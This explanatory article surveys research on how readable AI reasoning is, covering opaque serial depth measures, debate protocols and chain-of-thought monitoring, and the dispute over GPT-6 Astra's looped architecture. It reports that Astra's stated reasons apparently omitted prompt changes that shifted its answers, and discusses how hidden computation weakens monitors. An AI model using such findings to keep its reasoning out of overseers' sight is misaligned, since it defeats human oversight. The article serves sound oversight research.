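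In a small model, about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Language models that read the text mostly failed to find them. Du and colleagues trained others specially for the task, and more than half of the steps these ranked in the top 0.5% were influential when the final answer was wrong. When it was right, at most 16% were. (Both figures are for problems from the same sources as the training data.)

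However, these measures are better at detecting decisions than dependence between steps. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a model always evaluates correctly. Each written step may be necessary, but none changes the probability of the answer, because the model was certain to write it. Similarly, if a model never made a mistake on a walk around the eight-item cycle, every lookup would score zero even though each depends on the one before. Resampling alone can therefore make every step of a long serial computation look unimportant.

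### Reading a hundred thousand tokens

A chain of 100,000 tokens is roughly as long as a novel and takes about five hours to read. *LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, chess and other fields, requires chains of tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each step is manageable on its own, but the difficulty is keeping track of how the steps depend on one another.

Length is only an upper limit on that difficulty. If a model tries 34 separate approaches of 100 sentences each, its text has 3,400 sentences, but its longest chain of dependent sentences has only about 100. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) turns a chain of thought into a graph whose nodes are steps, labelled as reasoning, planning, reflection and so on, with edges from each step to the later ones it relates to. The longest path through this graph estimates the serial depth of the written argument.

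*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reports that this method has labelled 247,700 steps in 1,260 chains, or about 200 per chain, but that count does not imply hundreds of levels of dependence. However, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) finds that most chains run in a line with occasional branches that seldom merge again, and a line of reasoning can be deep. The edges between steps come from a reading of the text, so they may miss what the network actually used.

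Researchers have several ways to shorten the reading:

- **Grouping and summarising.** *ReTrace* (2025) uses language models to divide a long chain into parts and summarise each one.
- **Stopping early.** A reader who wants to know how the answer arose can concentrate on the text before the model's confidence jumps. With GPT-OSS, that still leaves about half the chain.
- **Ranking steps.** *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* proposes multiplying how uncertain a step is by how much depends on it, and reading the highest-scoring steps first. Its designers describe this as an untested idea, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that such scores would miss many of the steps that lead to right answers.
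- **Resampling.** This measures effects directly, but the cost grows with the square of the length. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so continuing from each sentence 100 times takes about 30 million tokens. For a chain of 100,000 tokens it would take about 17 billion.

A summary is most reliable when the steps repeat. If 3,000 of the sentences apply one rule to a changing table, a reader can learn the rule and check a sample of its uses. If the model changes its plan every few sentences, a short summary has to leave out some of the decisions. Researchers could test a summary by giving it to the model in place of the original text and seeing whether the model continues the same way.

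### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can also use computation for many attempts instead of one long one. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025) describes the common methods. In majority voting, the model answers many times independently, and the final answer is the most frequent one. In best-of-N, a separate scoring model picks the best attempt. Tree search builds the attempts in stages and uses scores to decide which partial solutions to extend.

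Independent attempts are easier to read than a single chain of the same total length, because they can be read in any order or divided among several readers. The voting rule also fully specifies how their answers are combined. In tree search, the record shows which branches the program abandoned, but the reason is often just a low score from a neural network, computed in a forward pass as opaque as any other.

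Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, showed that many short chains of thought sometimes cannot replace a long one. In their task, a model receives a shuffled list of links between points and has to say which of two targets connects to a starting point. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths of length *L*, and the starting point and both targets are endpoints of these paths.

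The proof assumes that a chain of thought gets information about the links only by looking up one point's neighbours at a time. About *L* lookups are enough to solve the problem, but with fewer than about half that number, the model is right exactly half the time. For paths of length 100, a chain of 49 lookups does no better than a coin toss, and neither does a vote among a million such chains, because each lacks the information to favour one target.

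A second version has a series of junctions, with a short and a long route between each junction and the next. A chain can be longer than the shortest path and still fail, because the model cannot identify the short routes in advance. If the chain can be up to 20% longer than the shortest path, the model's advantage over guessing is at most about 5 percentage points with 100 junctions and 0.25 points with 200. The number of votes needed to make up for this grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

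In experiments on small trained models and on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, slightly shorter chains also needed many more attempts to reach the same accuracy. The assumption about lookups matters because a transformer that used pointer doubling inside its layers could join long stretches of a path without writing down each point. Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved a result without that assumption, but it covers only chains of constant length and depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

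### Finding an answer and ruling out a better one

A path from the start to a target proves that the two are connected. Anyone can check the path link by link and ignore everything else the model tried. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that no path can prove that two points are not connected. Proving this requires listing every point reachable from the start and checking that no link leads out of the list.

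The same asymmetry appears in the search from Raschka's article, where a model had to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. Checking the answer, 3 and 7, takes one addition and one multiplication, however many failed guesses came before it. If the product were 23 and only positive whole numbers were allowed, there would be no solution, and a record showing this by search would have to include all five pairs, whose products are 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25.

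In larger problems the gap is enormous. A reader can verify a 30-move Sokoban solution by playing it. But with four possible moves at each turn, there are about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of 29 moves, and a proof that none of them works may have to rule out every one. Many sequences lead to the same position, which shortens the proof, but it can still be far too long to read. In a two-player game, even proving a win takes more than one line of play, because the winning side needs an answer to every reply.

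An invariant can replace the search. Two whole numbers that add up to 10 must be 5 − *d* and 5 + *d* for some whole number *d*, so their product is 25 − *d*<sup>2</sup>. For the product to be 23, *d*<sup>2</sup> would have to be 2, which no whole number satisfies. This line of algebra covers every pair, and a similar one would work for a sum of ten million. In Sokoban, a box stuck in a corner away from any target shows that no continuation can solve the puzzle. Without such an argument, a reader can confirm that nothing better exists only by checking the whole search tree or trusting the program that searched it.

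Most searches by language models examine only part of the search tree, so the best of a hundred attempts may not be the best possible solution. The record contains no evidence about solutions the model never tried.

### Checking one step at a time

Once a long computation is written down, people can check many steps at the same time, because checking a step requires only the result before it, the rule applied and the result after it.

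Debate reduces the work further by using one AI system to find another's mistakes. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed a version of it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the basic form, one system writes out its computation and the other flags a step as wrong. A human judge checks only that step, and the first system wins if the step is right.

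When a computation is too long to hand over in full, two systems can find the disputed step by repeated halving. Suppose they are asked which item is reached after eight steps from item 1 on the eight-item cycle, and the honest system answers item 1 while the dishonest one answers item 3.

| Question | Honest system | Dishonest system | Where the dispute must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the walk after four steps? | Item 7 | Item 7 | Steps 5 to 8 |
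| After six? | Item 8 | Item 2 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| After five? | Item 3 | Item 3 | Step 6 |

The judge looks up item 3 in the table, finds that it leads to item 8, and rules for the honest system. A dispute over a million steps would take 20 questions and still end with one lookup.

An earlier form of debate assumed that the honest system could simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest system needs to simulate only polynomially many steps, even if its opponent can run exponentially many. They extended the method to computations that rely on uncertain human judgements, as long as small changes in those judgements have little effect on the result. This excludes computations that amplify small errors from step to step.

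The method also needs steps a judge can evaluate, such as a lookup or a line of algebra. A vague sentence like "this approach seems promising" may have no right answer. If the actual computation took place in the activations, the debaters would be checking a written argument for the answer rather than the process that produced it.

Even when the debate works, the judge in the example learns only that item 3 leads to item 8 and that the walk ends at item 1. The judge does not learn that the cycle repeats every eight steps, and so could not predict the result of a longer walk. As with proofs too long to survey, people can have good reason to believe a result without knowing why it holds. The judge could learn why if the systems debated an invariant instead of the trace, but one of them would first have to find one short enough for the judge to follow.

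## Measuring serial computation that leaves no readable trace

A judge in a debate can check only the steps a model writes down, but the model takes many more between tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation a system can do between two points that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it in March 2026 to quantify the argument that long enough reasoning has to pass through the text.

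### Counting steps between readable points

The simplest measure would be the number of layers. But people disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer does more operations in sequence than a plain linear layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, with gates that work on numbers instead of bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. If a network computes the function *f*, its depth is

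Depth(*f*) = min<sub>*C*</sub> (length of the longest path in *C*)

Here *C* stands for any circuit that computes *f* and whose size grows only polynomially with the number of parameters.

Someone then has to mark certain values as readable, such as the prompt and the tokens the model writes. Each readable value *u* is some function *f*<sub>*u*</sub> of other readable values, and

opaque serial depth = max<sub>*u*</sub> Depth(*f*<sub>*u*</sub>)

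Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get theirs from the network's own operations:

1. Start at a readable value and trace back through the operations that produced it.
2. Count one step for an operation on one or two numbers. For an operation that combines *n* numbers, such as a sum, count log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, rounded up, because gates can combine pairs at the same time.
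3. Where an operation has several inputs, follow the one with the longest chain behind it.
4. Stop at the next readable value.
5. Do this for every readable value and keep the largest total.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
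| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9, but this is only an upper bound. With a single input and no added constants, the network multiplies positive inputs by one number and negative inputs by another. Under the definition, a single gate can do that, so the true depth is 1.

### Gemma 3 and other architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and with a program they wrote for the purpose:

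| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each takes 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text, and each takes 181 steps at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting tokens to and from activations adds 48 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 more.

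The program takes seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways to reduce the number of steps. For example, a weighted sum of six numbers takes four steps. If the network then adds a constant, the program counts a fifth step, although the constant could be included in the sum within the original four.

The bound grows very differently in other architectures. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of activations at each position, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of continuous thoughts:

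| Architecture | Growth of the bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | Each token ends the count |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | A path can go up a layer or on to the next token |
| Continuous chain of thought, if unreadable | *KL*(log *T* + log *D*) | Each thought adds a whole forward pass |
| Lasting memory made of activations | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Each stored item can build on earlier ones |

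For a model with 60 layers processing 100,000 tokens, the longest hidden path is 60 steps in a transformer but can be about 100,060 steps in a recurrent network.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, have less depth than ordinary ones. Their program gave such a model a bound of 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the model had only 28 layers and they measured it on 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later used the same program and found a higher bound for the mixture-of-experts model, with 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the ordinary Gemma 4 31B.

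### Redwood Research's version

The largest differences in these figures come from deciding which values people can read. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published a version in September 2026 that replaces most of this judgement with a rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a value as readable if it meets three conditions:

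- Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded activations.

They add that training must not pass error signals from later layers back through the value, because that could give it a meaning no person would recognise. Coconut's continuous thoughts don't meet this condition. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder wouldn't either if a model used them as its working memory, since training would push the words to encode activations regardless of what the words meant to a reader.

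A developer can apply these conditions before training a model, when it is still easy to choose a different design. However, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, so the tokens still count as readable even if training turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

Sheffield and colleagues also change the circuits. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10<sup>26</sup> gates. For a standard transformer, this gives approximately

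depth ≈ *L*(4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the residual stream, *S* is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from sums. Each layer has four sums over roughly the width of the stream, two in attention and two in the MLP, and attention also adds up information from *S* positions. The 17 covers smaller sums and operations on single numbers.

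Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 12 and 17, so each layer takes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, and the whole pass takes 60 × 82 = 4,920. Changing the design one feature at a time gives:

| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Original model | 4,920 |
| Text eight times as long | 5,100 |
| Twice the width | 5,160 |
| Eight loops of the whole stack | 39,360 |
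| A thousand latent steps | 4,920,000 |

A chain of thought of 100,000 tokens within the same maximum length would leave the depth at 4,920, because the count restarts at every token. Messages between models don't add to it either, if they are in text.

The figure for eight loops assumes that early loops on one token can't use the results of late loops on previous tokens. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a variant of Huginn in which loops share stored activations. The first loop on one token could then use the result of the last loop on the previous token, so the depth would grow with the length of the text. A state-space model such as Mamba has only moderately more depth than a transformer, even if the software runs it one token at a time, because it has a parallel shortcut.

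Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers in most open models. None of those that write a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Across these models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If this pattern holds and developers keep increasing training computation fivefold each year, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A developer can also double depth immediately by running every layer twice.

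### Two figures for one model

Figures from the two definitions are not on the same scale. Both teams worked out a bound for Gemma 3 1B:

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer with a 512-token window | 169 | 73 |
| Each layer that attends to the whole text | 181 | 79 |
| Everything else | 48 | 32 |
| Whole model | 4,490 | 1,954 |

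The difference comes mostly from the definition of a gate. Suppose a neuron multiplies two activations by fixed weights, adds the results and applies ReLU. This takes three steps by the first definition but only one by the second, because the result is a function of two numbers. Sheffield and colleagues also pack two 16-bit activations into each 32-bit number, which removes a level from many sums, and they calculate scaling factors while other operations are running.

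On Sheffield and colleagues' scale, the 60-layer model above is about two and a half times as deep as Gemma 3 1B. Mixing the two scales would make it look hardly deeper, at 4,920 against 4,490. There is no fixed conversion factor because the saving depends on which operations a model uses. Comparing two bounds on the same scale can also mislead if one team has looked harder for savings than the other.

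### What counts as readable

The teams also disagree about methods that feed a model a mixture of several token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they consist of familiar tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because a mixture has no counterpart in ordinary text. If a model took a thousand steps this way, its measured depth would differ by a factor of about a thousand depending on whether the mixtures counted as readable.

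To settle such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose asking whether people can use the value to answer questions about the model's reasoning, such as which theorem it relied on, and whether training mainly pushed the value to resemble human writing. Another check is to paraphrase the text and let the model continue. If it does worse, it may have been using something other than the meaning. But unfamiliar wording can also lower performance even if the model was relying only on meaning, so it should first get a little extra training on paraphrased text.

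DiffusionGemma, a Google model that doesn't write from left to right, best shows how much depends on these decisions. It fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens, then revises them all together up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for each position that mixes the embeddings of the tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

If those vectors are unreadable, the count runs through all 48 revisions. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it is based on. If the vectors are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is typically about a third as high.)

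To find out whether the vectors carry anything people can't read, Engels and colleagues removed most of their content. They kept token probabilities above 3% and made the rest uniform. DiffusionGemma scored as well as before on tests of maths, science and programming. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token in the final text at or near the same position. Most of what the model passes on therefore seems to be guesses at its final text.

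Some of DiffusionGemma's serial computation does not appear in its final answer. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in the digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. The final answer therefore omitted a necessary step in the calculation. Following the calculation would require reading the intermediate versions as well, which would make monitoring slower and more expensive.

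Engels and colleagues admit that their case for calling the vectors readable "is not airtight", and that a model with a longer canvas or different training might be less transparent. DiffusionGemma has high depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, regardless of the results of such experiments. A developer could reasonably want both, because the rule can be applied before training and the experiments test a particular trained model.

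### Capacity, use and explanation

Even with an agreed list of readable values, opaque serial depth measures only how much serial computation a design permits. A program can calculate the bound from the architecture alone, so it is the same for an untrained network as for a trained one. In the failed training run of Huginn, only eight of the 132 layers the model applied affected its output, but the bound would have been the same if all of them had.

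Some steps also add depth without plausibly adding room for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with two long normalisation procedures that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers. These procedures have no learned parameters, but together they add about 12,200 steps to the model's depth by Sheffield and colleagues' count. Without them, the longest remaining path would be 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to steps that do little computation.

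Their measure also misses a switch from exchanging text to exchanging activations if each model already has a long hidden chain of its own. The longest chain might grow only a little, while the amount of hidden parallel computation could become far larger. They propose tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

A low figure also doesn't mean that people can explain the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a text diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, so the depth between them is only one forward pass, but neither shows why the answer changed. A computation with a high figure can still be explainable. For example, a network that applied Rule 110 a million times would probably have enormous depth but a very short step rule.

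### What models can do without writing

A more direct approach is to measure what models achieve when they have to answer immediately. Researchers often summarise the results as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Gould, Ward and colleagues built a large set of tests for this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how OpenAI's Astra performed on them when instructed to give its final answer as its first token.

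Astra did too well for the tests to give a precise answer. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers had too few failures on long tasks to tell where its performance drops off. They tried adding imaginary benchmarks with much longer tasks, on which they assumed Astra would always fail:

| Short-answer benchmarks included | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
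| 31 real ones | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Real ones plus three imaginary ones, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Real ones plus ten imaginary ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The researchers' most likely figure, 15 to 40 minutes, therefore rests partly on results they assumed. They would be very surprised if Astra could do tasks of many hours without writing, and point out that it already fails many short puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from maths problems alone.

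Astra's estimated horizon also varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. It was about 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from a record of actions. On the 16 benchmarks that gave usable estimates, it was typically two or three minutes, about the same as the overall figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. But those 16 exclude the benchmarks on which Astra was nearly perfect, so they probably understate its ability. The overall estimate falls to between one and two minutes if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

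These horizons measure more than serial depth. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but pointer doubling can do this in four rounds. Adding only the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of a question raised Astra's score on competition maths from 77% to about 89%. In an ordinary transformer, such tokens add parallel computation but hardly any depth, like the pause tokens in the Coconut experiments. A model's horizon can also rise without any change in its architecture, because the model has learned a shortcut or memorised more.

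### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument about Astra began just before its release on 3 September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. In *Astra*, Reece (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called looping.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. *Astra appears to think without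 showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models.

Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is much shallower than a model that takes a thousand latent steps. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and the statement does not cover the models in between. Sheffield and colleagues think those may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and the predecessor had 80, a model that applied 240 layers would fit Pachocki's statement and still be three times as deep as the predecessor.

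OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors are substantially worse at judging Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought than they were with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, another model read Astra's reasoning on a task and answered a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

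Most of the difference came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when its chains of thought were longer, but it remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions. In both, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it wrote seemed independent of the change. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, though this was partly due to quirks of individual tests.

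### Architecture or capability?

People who accept these results still disagree about the cause. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, considers whether looping is related to hidden reasoning and concludes that a more capable model needs less text because it makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often. A Chinese edition of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, includes a comparison with two earlier models. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

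This explanation fits the finding that most of the gap disappears at longer lengths. It fits less well with the two tests where the gap remained, since making fewer mistakes would not lead a model to leave out what influenced it. But looping would not obviously do that either.

Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the large rise in what Astra can do without writing. OpenAI says this ability may have grown about tenfold. Open models had hardly become deeper since GPT-4, so even a doubling of depth would break the trend, and it would have coincided with this rise. But the timing alone doesn't show that depth caused the rise, and Astra's training also differs from its predecessor's.

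OpenAI's Pachocki said that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming more fragile "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", but he was describing the general trend, which doesn't rule out that architecture contributed in Astra's case. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why Astra has become better at controlling its chain of thought, for example by writing it only in lowercase when told to. In chains of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning and was associated with the ability to answer without writing. It does not similarly rule out architecture as an explanation for the fall in monitorability or the greater ability to answer immediately.

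Both explanations could also be true, because looping may have helped make Astra more capable. To separate them, OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare their chains of thought at the same level of ability. If the looped model wrote less or left out more, its architecture would be responsible. If the two wrote alike, capability would be the better explanation.

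Outsiders can't run that comparison on Astra. Pachocki promised more details of its architecture, but the system card's change log, which runs to 29 September 2026, lists only corrections, revised evaluations and sections on related products. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose architecture is public, calculating both with equal care. This would reveal little about a secret design. These figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, would show how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor, which a comparison with GPT-4 cannot show.
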